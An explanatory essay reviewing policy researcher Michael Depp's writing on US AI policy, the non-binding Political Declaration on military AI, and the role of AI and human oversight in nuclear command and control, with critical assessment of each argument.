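# Michael Depp on AI safety, military AI and international agreements

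## Who is Michael Depp, and what has Depp said about US AI policy?

Michael Depp is a policy researcher who writes about military uses of artificial intelligence (AI), including in nuclear weapon systems, and about the agreements rival governments might reach on them. Most of this work comes from Depp's time as a research associate at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense and foreign policy think tank in Washington. The body of work is small and includes no technical research on AI. Depp has written a few short opinion articles alone, others with colleagues, and several signed comments in documents that CNAS issued as a group.

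### Career and the CNAS project

According to CNAS's profile page *Michael Depp*, Depp has degrees from Bard College and New York University and worked on technology policy as a program coordinator at the EastWest Institute, a conflict-prevention organization. Depp then worked at Observer Research Foundation America, the US arm of the Indian think tank ORF. ORF's contributor page *Michael Depp* lists Depp in its Cyberspace Cooperation Initiative and includes a survey of 5G networks in the Indo-Pacific that Depp wrote with Nikhila Natarajan and Trisha Ray in April 2021. By August 2023 Depp was at CNAS.

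Depp has since left, probably after March 17, 2025, the date of the last dated paper that gives the post as current. No dated announcement has turned up. The profile page still gives the old job, but the author notes that CNAS now attaches to its 2023 and 2024 papers call Depp a former research associate. Depp has kept writing on the subject with Paul Scharre, the executive vice president of CNAS. In June 2026, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) returned to an argument about nuclear weapons that they had first made in 2024.

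Depp worked on a project that CNAS (2022) launched on August 17, 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. CNAS gave two reasons for the project. First, AI systems can fail in ways their users do not expect, which is more dangerous in a weapon than in an office. Second, militaries react to each other, so one country rushing to adopt AI can make every country less safe. The project was to study how to prevent catastrophic AI failures, how the US Defense Department could make sure its systems were safe, and how governments might use control over computing power to govern AI. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, funded it. CNAS has also renamed the project, from "Safety and Stability" to "Security and Stability". The current project description, CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*, adds two research topics, Chinese decision-making and the risk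 of losing control of AI agents.

### Some terms

As a working definition, strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first or to escalate in a crisis. The historian Francis J. Gavin argues in the Texas National Security Review (2025) that people often use the term without defining it clearly. Stability depends heavily on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still hit back. If both sides are sure they have it, neither gains much by striking first. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the same journal, AI's effect on stability will fundamentally depend on second-strike capability.

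Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures and systems that detect an attack, inform leaders, and carry or block an order to use nuclear weapons. AI could be used at any of those points, so people often discuss keeping a "human in the loop", which means requiring a person to take part in a decision before a system acts on it. This requirement is weaker than it sounds because of automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's output too much and stop using their own judgment. An officer could formally meet the requirement while approving whatever the screen recommends.

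In diplomacy, a norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, and it need not be legally binding. A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a hotline, a notification or an exchange of information, that lowers the risk of misunderstanding between rivals without limiting their weapons. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop about such measures. Depp was one of its 23 authors, alongside staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Because it has so many authors, the paper is poor evidence of Depp's own views.

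### Two early arguments: the AI race and the kinds of risk

Depp's earliest known statement on AI is *Rethinking the artificial intelligence race*, an essay ORF published on February 26, 2021. Depp argued that observers were wrong to judge which country was "ahead" in AI by who was deploying it or planning to, as they often did. AI systems were costly, hard to understand, and easy to spoil with bad data, since errors in as little as 3% of the training examples could sharply reduce performance. An organization that gives an important job to such a system therefore reveals more about its willingness to take risks than about how good the system is.

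Depp applied the same reasoning to human oversight. An organization that keeps a human in the loop is probably satisfied with its present arrangements and wants to make them more efficient. One that settles for a human *on* the loop, lightly supervising an AI that runs almost alone, tolerates more risk and is perhaps trying to catch up with or overtake a competitor. Spending on particular projects is no better a measure, since the money may go into dead ends or be meant to fool rivals.

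Depp instead proposed counting the ordinary measures of scientific capacity: scientists as a share of the population, papers and citations, general research spending, universities, and science students. It is best to use several at once, because any single number is easy to game. Depp therefore advised governments that want to lead to educate people, admit foreign talent, simplify their research grants and make sure that scientists can get hardware, and to worry less about picking a favored project.

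Some of the premises have not held up. Depp wrote that general AI was "likely to remain elusive if not impossible" and that each problem needs its own design, so that an AI that directs traffic is worthless at driving a car. Within a few years, single models were writing software, doing mathematics and answering questions on almost anything. The list of measures is also weak because it relies on universities and papers, whereas the strongest models have come from a few companies with enormous stocks of chips. But the central point about deployment doesn't depend on those premises. A military can rush a poor system into service in 2026 as easily as it could in 2021, and outsiders would still be wrong to mistake this for technical strength.

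By 2023 the debate had shifted from AI races to AI's dangers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, had called for a halt to the most advanced AI systems. The Distributed AI Research Institute wanted attention on present-day exploitation and inequality. Depp responded in *Weighing the Risks*, which the law and policy site Just Security published on June 30, 2023.

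Depp proposed sorting AI risks by who can deal with them. Bias, privacy breaches, the exploitation of workers and corporate power are existing problems that AI makes worse, and governments already have regulations and standards for them. Fake media and job losses are also familiar, but AI might make them so much larger that they become new problems. These are hard to plan for far in advance. Depp notes that people once drew up schemes to retrain truck drivers when artists had more to fear. He therefore thinks governments should be ready to work with civil society as the problems appear. The risk of losing control of powerful AI systems is mainly for the companies and researchers who build them to address, while government funds research and regulates models. Because different people do each job, Depp argues, there is no need to choose between them, and arguing over short-term and long-term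 risks may only delay regulation of any kind.

This is a sensible way out of a tiresome argument, but it ignores that legislators have limited time, which the two camps were partly fighting over. The last assignment also doesn't fit Depp's own examples, which include a lethal autonomous weapon gone haywire. A defense ministry buys such a weapon and decides what safeguards to demand, so leaving the matter chiefly to private labs seems odd. Depp also wanted AI researchers to "go beyond government regulators" in their caution, but didn't explain why competing companies would do so.

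Depp has also written for the *South China Morning Post*, *The National Interest* and the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, according to CNAS and Just Security's author page *Michael Depp*. Neither source links specific titles to those outlets, and it is unclear which of the pieces concern AI.

### Biden's executive order

President Joe Biden signed a broad executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. It required companies training the most powerful models to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, about five times what GPT-4 had reportedly needed, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies did not need approval before releasing a model, and Scharre pointed out that the order left open what would happen if officials found a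 company's safety measures inadequate.

CNAS (2023) published reactions the same day and an annotated text of the order, *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), on November 2. Neither contains joint recommendations. Each comment is attributed to one person, and the commentators had different priorities. For instance, Sam Howell wanted Congress to let in more skilled workers, while Scharre argued for export controls that would stop companies from publishing the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of the most advanced models.

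Depp's statement on the first day was mostly warm, but sharper about American leadership abroad. Depp wanted new proposals soon, with the agreement of other countries, saying "it is not enough to just continually claim a leadership role." Depp also welcomed the attempt to rely on large technology companies for global leadership while keeping the market open to competitors, but expected that balance to be difficult to maintain.

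Depp signed five notes in the annotated text. Biden's order required agencies to assess every year how AI might endanger critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Depp called this requirement, together with the order's limits on dangerous models, a good template for combining work on the AI itself with other defenses. Depp thought people were overlooking the order's copyright provision, which mattered because a change in the law could alter how companies train language models. Depp also wrote that higher pay for the government's AI staff was necessary but would rarely match private salaries.

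The other two notes are about diplomacy, the subject closest to Depp's own work. Biden wanted the State Department to lead efforts toward an international framework for AI risks. Depp asked where such a framework would be based, what it would cover and who would take part, then praised the administration for committing to lead without specifying the result. This is slightly at odds with the demand, three days earlier, for something concrete. The administration could satisfy both by taking small steps now and leaving the framework's final form open, but Depp named no first step. On technical standards, a traditional area of cooperation between states, Depp warned that even defining terms can be subtly political and that agreement would be harder than it looked. Military AI was outside this part of the order. Josh Wallin of CNAS expected the administration to pursue it through the Political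 Declaration, a non-binding US-led statement on responsible military use of AI.

Depp had written that success would need an early and lasting commitment. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, less than fifteen months after it was issued.

### The national security memorandum

Biden's order had also called for a separate memorandum on AI in defense and intelligence, which he issued on October 24, 2024. At nearly 40 pages, it was the fullest statement of US policy on the subject up to then, according to *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* from CSIS, another Washington think tank. Biden told agencies to lead the world in developing safe AI, to use powerful AI for national security with suitable safeguards, and to work on international rules. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute became AI companies'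 main contact for voluntary safety tests.

Twelve researchers annotated the text in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), again under their own names. Scharre urged easier entry for foreign scientists. Noah Greene wanted fewer legal barriers to sharing AI systems with European allies. Depp signed three notes, each at most three sentences long.

One note corrects the emphasis of the 2021 essay, whether or not Depp meant it to. The government had funded or guided most of the earlier technologies that Biden's text celebrates, such as radar and satellite navigation, but not AI. Depp concluded that Washington would have to change the way it engages with technology, but did not say how. Another note concerns the AI supply chain. Officials had paid far more attention to keeping chip technology away from rivals than to protecting their own supply, which runs largely through allied countries. Depp thought that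 recent Israeli supply chain attacks, and fears that bad weather would stop production, were reasons to take disruption more seriously. In the last note, Depp argued that if the United States wants other countries to follow its norms, it should build on initiatives that already have support and keep its own documents consistent with each other.

US policy did not stay consistent after the election. Vivek Chilukuri, who directs the technology program at CNAS, had warned that any deadline after January 20, 2025 would depend on the next administration, and the supply chain study that Depp commented on was due that April. On January 23, Trump ordered a review of all actions that agencies had taken under Biden's revoked order, which would include the memorandum. It is unclear how much of the memorandum still binds agencies in late 2026. The AI Safety Institute continued to operate, and in June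 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### The AI Action Plan

Trump's January order also required an AI Action Plan, and the White House asked the public for ideas. Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues (2025) replied on March 17 with seventeen recommendations in *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan*. They wanted faster construction of secure data centers, more foreign talent, tighter export controls on AI chips, better protection of AI labs against theft, screening of orders for synthetic genes, and quicker military adoption of AI.

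Depp is one of eight authors here, listed alphabetically, and no passage is credited to Depp individually. Depp wrote an article alone on one of the recommendations, regular talks with China through a working group on AI, but that doesn't establish that Depp drafted the recommendation, which the other seven also signed. The eight write of securing American "dominance" and describe European regulation as well-intentioned but too burdensome, whereas in 2023 Depp said that much work on regulation remained to be done. Depp may have changed position, but it is equally possible that the group chose language a new administration would accept.

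The administration released its plan on July 23, 2025. CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reproduces the opening lines, which describe the United States as being in a race for global dominance in AI. The plan includes several of the group's ideas, among them stronger enforcement of chip controls, gene synthesis screening and military adoption. It does not include the group's ideas on foreign talent. On China, it calls for countering Beijing's influence in international bodies but does not propose a working group. The White House had received more than 10,000 comments, many of them asking for similar things, so the overlap is weak evidence that the group influenced the plan. Trump later signed another executive order, on "advanced" AI and security. Wayne Crews discussed it in *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute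 (CEI), a think tank that generally opposes regulation. He was pleased that the order rejected formal licensing and advance clearance of models, but saw hints of a growing government role in deciding which models count as "frontier" and which companies count as "trusted partners".

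## Can a non-binding declaration restrain military AI?

Depp wrote about the Political Declaration in April 2023 and March 2024 for Lawfare, a site on law and national security. The State Department had released the first version on February 16, 2023, in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a conference series that the Netherlands began. Depp liked the text but thought its main failing was that no country except the United States had signed it.

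### What the declaration asks of states

The first version lists twelve practices and the revised version ten. Both ask states to use legal reviews or similar steps to ensure that their military AI complies with international law. States should make the data and methods behind their systems auditable, minimize unintended bias, and have senior officials oversee the systems with the gravest consequences. They should also give each system a well-defined use, test it for that use throughout its life, and train its operators to understand its limits.

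In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official who worked on the declaration, and Jenks explain some of its less obvious wording. "Military AI capabilities" includes weapons, software that advises commanders, and even payroll and recruitment systems. The text says "unintended" bias because a military may want some bias, for instance in software that favors air defense officers for promotion. Only a state's own defense staff need to be able to carry out audits. The declaration creates no new legal obligations.

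A state that signs the declaration takes on no duty that others can enforce or even easily check. If the declaration restrains anyone, it has to do so as a norm, by making it embarrassing for a government to be caught violating it.

### Depp's argument for norms

In *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023), Depp argued that a non-binding declaration was a better way to start than a treaty. Its practices are broad enough that many countries should be able to accept them easily. Norms can also keep up with fast-changing technology better than a treaty can. Starting with norms also doesn't rule out a treaty later, and if enough countries accept them, they could become its blueprint.

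Depp noted that the declaration covered more ground than the Call to Action, the Hague summit's own statement. According to Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026), though, the United States had hoped to define irresponsible behavior "in far more granular detail" than the Call to Action did. The declaration is still much vaguer than a treaty would be.

The evidence supports Depp's point about speed. Since 2013, states have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, mainly under a UN convention on conventional weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) reports that after more than a decade they still had no agreed definition of these weapons. There is much less evidence for the claim that norms are "likely to be more effective in constraining troubling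 behavior". Depp gave no example of a voluntary norm that changed what a military built or how it fought.

### Too weak or too strict?

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups, wanted a treaty, and more than 80 states wanted negotiations on new international rules. In *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023), the campaign objected that the text prohibits nothing, not even weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control. The text also doesn't limit where or for how long an autonomous weapon may operate. The campaign accused the United States of going backwards. The United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom had already proposed at the UN that states prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, but the declaration does neither.

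Depp replied that treaty talks had stalled and that the United States, Russia and China, the three countries any treaty most needed, had obstructed earlier efforts. That is a reasonable answer to people who expect a treaty soon, but an odd defense of a document written by one of those countries. It also doesn't address the campaign's sharper complaint that Washington could have included its own proposed prohibitions in a non-binding text but left them out.

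Depp's reply is stronger on the campaign's alternative, which has problems too. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that states that lose patience with consensus can negotiate elsewhere. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions came about this way. But such a treaty binds only the states that join, and one on autonomous weapons might well leave out the militaries with the most advanced AI.

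Charles Dunlap, a retired major general and former senior Air Force lawyer, had the opposite worry. In *The law and the U.S.’ new declaration on military uses of AI* (2023), published on a Duke University site, Dunlap argued that commanders and the public had grown used to rules of engagement much stricter than the law of war after twenty years of fighting insurgents. Dunlap thought that carrying those habits into a large war against a ruthless enemy with its own AI weapons could lead to a catastrophic defeat. Dunlap therefore wanted the United States to obey existing law strictly, refuse significant limits beyond it, and keep opposing a treaty.

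Depp presents Dunlap's warning as a claim that the declaration itself restricts the United States. Dunlap's view was milder. He called the declaration "a useful starting point" and welcomed it as a way to prevent regulation that didn't serve American interests. His warning was mostly about what Washington might agree to next. Depp answered that it helps to announce good practices early because engineers have to build them in from the start, and that a weapon with unintended biases or erratic behavior is no use to anyone.

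Depp's reply is convincing for testing, training and unintended bias, but if a sensible military would attend to all of these for its own sake, it isn't clear what the declaration restrains. Some limits do put a military at a disadvantage, such as waiting for a person to check a target when the enemy doesn't, and the reply doesn't help with those. Depp could have said that militaries in a hurry skip even the testing that is in their own interest, which is close to the reason CNAS gave for its project. That would be a better defense of the declaration, though it would make the declaration more modest than Depp describes.

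Dunlap's post included another criticism, which Depp didn't take up. The law professor Mike Schmitt had written to Dunlap that some of these "best practices", such as reviewing new weapons, are already legal duties, and that the label must not lead states to treat them as optional. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) makes a similar complaint about all documents of this kind, arguing that vague talk of "responsibility" risks erasing obligations that states already have. If so, adopting a non-binding norm as a first step towards a binding one can do harm.

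### The revised text

*The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) describes growing support for the revised declaration. Depp counts 31 signatories when the United States announced it in November 2023 (Steene and Jenks give 32) and more than 50 by March 2024. More than half were European, but Libya, Singapore and the Dominican Republic had also signed. An American official told Breaking Defense that it was not a "usual suspects" list.

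The United States had to change the text to get so many countries to agree. Dunlap's post reprints the original practices, so readers can compare them with the revised version of the U.S. Department of State's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended bias | "Deliberate steps" to minimize it | "Proactive steps" to minimize it |
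| Auditing | Auditable methods, data and documents | Also transparent, but only to the state's own defense staff |
| Training | Users understand a system's abilities and limits | Training should also reduce automation bias |
| Human judgment | Care includes "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Phrase removed |
| Shutting down faulty systems | A required ability | An example of a suitable safeguard |
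| Protecting civilians | Not mentioned in the list | States should consider using AI for it |
| Further talks | A separate practice, which covers arms exports | A closing pledge, with no mention of exports |
| Nuclear weapons | Human control of all critical actions | Removed |

Depp took "proactive" to mean fixing bias before it appears. That may be right, but Steene and Jenks note that NATO's AI principles already used the word, while "deliberate" came from the Pentagon's, so the drafters may just have preferred NATO's wording. Depp called the new auditing language sturdier. It does add transparency, but it also makes explicit that the auditors all work for the military they audit. The mention of automation bias is a clear improvement, as Depp said.

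The new version's closing pledges still include continuing to discuss the practices and promoting them, so Depp was wrong to write that it had "completely abandoned" that commitment. A week before his article came out, the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries for this purpose, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The new version did drop the promise to discuss exports, which might have extended the practices to buyers who hadn't signed.

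Apart from the nuclear clause, Depp thought every change was either an improvement or exceedingly minor. This seems too generous. In 2023 Depp had listed human judgment among the declaration's main demands, but the revised text only calls for training that enables people to make "context-informed judgments". The ability to switch off a malfunctioning system also matters a good deal, but states can now satisfy the text with another safeguard instead.

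### Why the nuclear clause failed

The original declaration called for states to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. In 2023 Depp expected this to be "relatively easy to agree with broadly", since no country had said it wanted AI to control nuclear launches, but the clause was dropped within months.

Depp's explanation in 2024 was that many of the signatories, which mostly have no nuclear weapons, did not want to legitimize them. A country that considers nuclear weapons unacceptable may not want to sign a rule about how to use them properly, even if it agrees with the rule. The 2023 prediction was based only on whether anyone disagreed with the content. Palayer and Bruun give the same explanation, but they cite Depp for it, so it isn't independent confirmation.

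The objection can't have been absolute, since many states without nuclear weapons were evidently willing to accept the sentence in a different document. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* reported that about 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" with almost the same words on human control at the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024. China declined to endorse it. Depp had also wanted to move the sentence elsewhere, starting with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the P5).

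### Which countries to persuade

Depp's advice on recruiting signatories changed between the two articles. In 2023 he advised the United States to begin with NATO and other close allies such as Australia and Japan, which had similar politics and already worked closely with its forces. By 2024 most of these had signed, and Depp pointed out that talking only to those who already agree "does little to change behavior". He now advised the United States to seek support from undecided governments in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia.

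This was a sensible progression, but in the same article Depp then named two American allies, Norway and the Philippines, as top priorities. He reasoned that the United States might want to base autonomous systems in the Philippines, and that allies that distrust such systems may refuse to operate alongside them. Those are good reasons to want their signatures, but they are about making alliances work, and nobody was worried that Norway would build autonomous weapons recklessly.

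It is also doubtful that the other governments were undecided, since many of them firmly wanted something stronger. Latin American and Caribbean officials called in February 2023 for urgent negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Dueling Views on AI, Autonomous Weapons*. West African states did the same in April 2024. The Philippines co-sponsored a draft treaty text in 2023, and in 2025 Norway joined 41 other states in saying they were ready to negotiate an instrument of some kind, as Bruun and colleagues record.

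Countries that want a treaty could still sign the declaration. Austria has sponsored the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons and was among the five countries picked to chair the declaration's working groups. This supports Depp's point that accepting norms doesn't stop a country from seeking a treaty. Countries with powerful militaries that want neither are a harder problem, and Depp offered little on how to win them over to the declaration as a whole.

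### After the Biden administration

Fifty-eight states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, according to Palayer and Bruun, and no later count seems to be available. Its working groups were to share advice on testing, training and legal reviews. Under Trump, the United States "has suspended its efforts" on the declaration, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). Depp's 2023 warning that it "could easily die on the vine" without significant American effort has roughly come true.

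Some of the declaration's content survives in American policy. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes it alongside agreements to put eight companies' AI on classified military networks. The memorandum places responsibility for using AI within the chain of command. Former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, quoted in Fudan University (2026), sees significant continuity with Biden's rules on this point. So the United States may keep following parts of the norm while no longer asking other countries to.

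The REAIM summits have also lost support. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries endorsed the closing document (Pandey, *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*, 2026). The United States and China did not. About sixty countries had backed each of the earlier documents (Horowitz and Kahn, *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*). Delegates quoted in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) said that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitate. Depp was right that voluntary commitments can spread quickly, but the drop in endorsements shows that support for them can also fall quickly.

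Meanwhile, the slow UN process has continued. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold talks on military AI, with the United States and Russia voting against. The talks were held in Geneva on June 15–17, 2026. Just Security reports that most states wanted a permanent UN process and that China was supportive. Russia attended and insisted that any process work by consensus, which would give it a veto. The United States did not attend, having called UN decisions on the future of AI a gross violation of national sovereignty. The other states could still borrow the declaration's practices, so it could become a blueprint as Depp hoped, though not under American leadership.

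It is harder to tell whether the declaration ever changed how the United States fights. In the air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, US forces reportedly used Palantir's Maven system to identify priority targets and help select munitions, and some critics blamed targeting errors and civilian casualties on over-reliance on AI, according to Human Rights Watch. A strike on a school in Minab is one disputed case. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The revised declaration calls for states to train their people not to over-trust machines, but it gives nobody outside the Pentagon a way to find out whether US forces over-trusted them in this campaign.

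## What role should AI have in nuclear command?

Depp's most detailed work on nuclear weapons is *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024), an article for the national security website War on the Rocks. Depp and Scharre think AI could make nuclear war less likely if militaries use it for the right jobs, so they don't want to keep it out of nuclear command and control altogether. They want the United States to decide which jobs those are, and then to persuade the other nuclear powers.

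### The benefits

Depp and Scharre expect AI to improve early warning and to make retaliatory forces more resilient. Either would strengthen deterrence by making a surprise attack less likely to succeed. They explain neither benefit in much detail. Michael Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that software that recognizes a missile launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, describes a case from 1962, when American intelligence had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographs of the same ship unloading in Cuba. Analysts didn't connect the photographs until January 1963, so American commanders had been planning to bomb and invade the island without this evidence that nuclear warheads might be there.

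However, a military can also use AI to look for its enemy's retaliatory forces. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general who once directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warns that a country might be tempted to strike first if it feared that AI could reliably find its submarines and mobile missile launchers. Horowitz doubts that finding them will be easy, because mobile launchers would move while the attacker was passing on their position, and underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly. Depp and Scharre count AI's effect on second-strike forces purely as a benefit, but AI could also make those forces more vulnerable.

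### Perimeter, Petrov and the Patriots

Their main example of dangerous automation is Perimeter, a dead hand system that the Soviet Union reportedly built in the 1980s in case an American strike killed its leaders. By their account it works roughly like this:

1. Someone activates the system. Until then it does nothing.
2. A network of sensors looks for signs of a nuclear attack.
3. If the sensors detect one, the system waits a set time for a signal from senior commanders.
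4. If no signal comes, it bypasses the normal chain of command and gives launch authority to a fairly junior officer on duty.

Russian officials called Perimeter "combat ready" in 2011 and said in 2018 that they had improved it. But Horowitz notes that experts disagree about how the system functioned and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it.

Perimeter had a sensible purpose, because leaders who know that retaliation is certain don't need to launch at the first alarm. But even with a human in the loop, a false reading and a broken communications link could leave the decision to a junior officer with good reason to believe that the country's leaders are dead.

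In 1983 Soviet warning computers reported that a handful of American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought this was suspiciously few for a real attack, and ground radars hadn't picked them up. He correctly reported a malfunction. Depp and Scharre think this shows that people understand context in a way that machines often don't. The example is only partly convincing, because a simple rule could have checked the radars, though knowing that a real attack would be bigger took some understanding of American strategy. A single case is also weak evidence of how often officers judge well.

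At the start of the Iraq war in 2003, US Army Patriot air defense systems shot down two friendly aircraft, even though soldiers were in the loop both times. The soldiers didn't fully understand the highly automated system they were operating, so they weren't effectively in control of it.

Depp and Scharre think a human in the loop is not enough, partly because of automation bias. Horowitz describes an experiment in which people monitored a system, some with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable indicators contradicted it. Depp and Scharre add that even someone who distrusts a machine can't watch it for hours, then suddenly spot the fault and take over correctly. They want the military to plan for this when it designs systems, trains operators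 and writes procedures.

### Six questions for the Pentagon

American policy on the matter comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), in which the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop. The promise covers "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. It doesn't mention AI, though it plainly applies to it. Depp and Scharre call it a landmark, then ask what it means in practice:

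1. Which actions are "critical"? Only those immediately around the president, or also those further down the chain of command?
2. When is AI appropriate and good for nuclear stability, and which uses are most valuable?
3. What safeguards should there be against mistakes, malfunctions and attempts to fool the software?
4. How should software present its findings to people?
5. How much of the underlying data should people review themselves?
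6. Is the human only a backup in case the AI fails, or should people do the analysis, develop the options and make the recommendations?

The article's most useful example comes under its fourth question. Suppose software can spot a missile being fueled. It might display "fueling", which is what it has detected, and an analyst may then look for more information. Or it might display "preparing to launch", a conclusion that would be wrong if the crew were only running a test. A program manager could act on this distinction tomorrow, at almost no cost.

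The United States already requires two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and ground radars, to confirm a missile attack, a practice called dual phenomenology. Depp and Scharre ask whether the military should apply a similar safeguard to AI by using two systems with different algorithms and training data.

How much this would help depends on whether the two systems make the same mistakes. Suppose, using invented numbers rather than Depp and Scharre's, that each system raises a false alarm in 1 case in 100. If their errors are independent, both raise one in only 1 case in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100). But if half of each system's errors come from a cause that affects both, both raise one in about 1 case in 200. That is fifty times as often as with independent errors, and the second system only halves the false alarm rate.

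Multiple AI warning systems could realistically fail for the same reason. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, describes a false alarm in November 1979, when a training tape ended up in an operational US warning computer. Because a realistic training tape contains all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, Lin thinks an AI combining that data would almost certainly have concluded that the attack was real. A second AI reading the same data would have reached the same conclusion, even if it had been trained differently. Separate sensors therefore probably matter more than separate algorithms, and someone needs to be able to check evidence from entirely outside the system.

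Requiring both systems to agree also means missing more real attacks. If each system misses 1 attack in 100, and the misses are independent, the combined system misses nearly 2 in 100. The United States can probably accept that. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the country's nuclear forces can withstand a first attack, so it doesn't rely on launching while enemy missiles are still in the air. A country that expected to lose its weapons in the first strike might prefer to risk more false alarms.

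Depp and Scharre mostly leave their questions for the Pentagon to answer. Lin goes further on the second question. He considers a use of AI less risky if mistakes matter little, companies already do something similar, people have time to check the output, there is a clear right answer to compare it with, the rest of the system works without the AI, and the damage from a failure can be limited. Predictive maintenance, which means replacing parts shortly before they break, does well by these criteria. Warning of a missile attack does badly, because the stakes are enormous, people may have only minutes to check the output, and developers would have to train the software on simulated attacks. So a benefit that Depp and Scharre put near the top comes from one of the riskiest uses, which they could have said more plainly.

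The first question is also still open. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found that states had yet to define clearly which actions must stay under human oversight. The Trump administration repeated the American promise in May 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Its version omits the phrase "all actions critical to", which removes the imprecise word "critical" without adding anything more precise.

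### Dead hand systems

Depp and Scharre think current policy appears to forbid an American version of Perimeter, but they want the government to rule one out explicitly. This seems wise, because the existing wording is about decisions by the President, and a dead hand is meant to work when there may be no president left to decide.

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued for an automated nuclear response system because leaders were running out of time to respond to an attack. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles cut the warning to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched ones to about 15, while a hypersonic cruise missile, flying at least five times the speed of sound, might leave six. They suggested that the president could choose responses to different attacks in advance. AI would then detect an attack, pick the matching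 response and direct the strike. This would go well beyond the Soviet Perimeter system as most people describe it. They admitted that AI often fails, and they cared more about getting people to face the problem than about this particular solution.

Depp and Scharre reply that the United States should strengthen its second-strike forces instead of "gambling humanity's future on an algorithm". Lowther and McGiffin had already considered this option and objected that it meant accepting many American deaths in the first strike, possibly losing the country's leaders, and changing expensive modernization plans, for instance by moving missiles from silos to trucks and trains. Depp and Scharre don't answer these objections, but the one about American deaths is weak, because a dead hand doesn't stop incoming missiles either. Like a secure second-strike force, it saves lives only if it deters the attack.

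The possible loss of the country's leaders is a more serious problem. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, a presidential plane that can refuel in the air, or letters of last resort, sealed orders that a submarine commander opens if the government has been destroyed. These options leave the final act to a person and are much less likely to start a war because of a software bug. He also points out that some ballistic missile submarines are always at sea and would survive a surprise attack on Washington.

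Depp and Scharre also liked the idea of a legal ban, since a later administration couldn't drop it without Congress. Congress had set a precedent in the 1980s by requiring an "affirmative human decision" before strategic missile defenses could be used. A bipartisan bill from April 2023 would have denied money to any system that launched nuclear weapons without "meaningful human control". Congress later adopted a weaker measure in the defense act for fiscal year 2025, which made it US policy that AI must not weaken the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear orders, as the Arms Control Association quotes it. The policy doesn't protect the information that leads a president to give an order.

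### Nuclear weapons on drones

Depp and Scharre's concern about nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles applies to vehicles that can come back, such as drones, and not to missiles, which have never had crews. A government that launches a nuclear missile has decided on a nuclear strike, but it could send a nuclear-armed drone on patrol, as a threat or to have it nearby, without having decided to attack anyone. The government would then depend on the drone's software and communications link.

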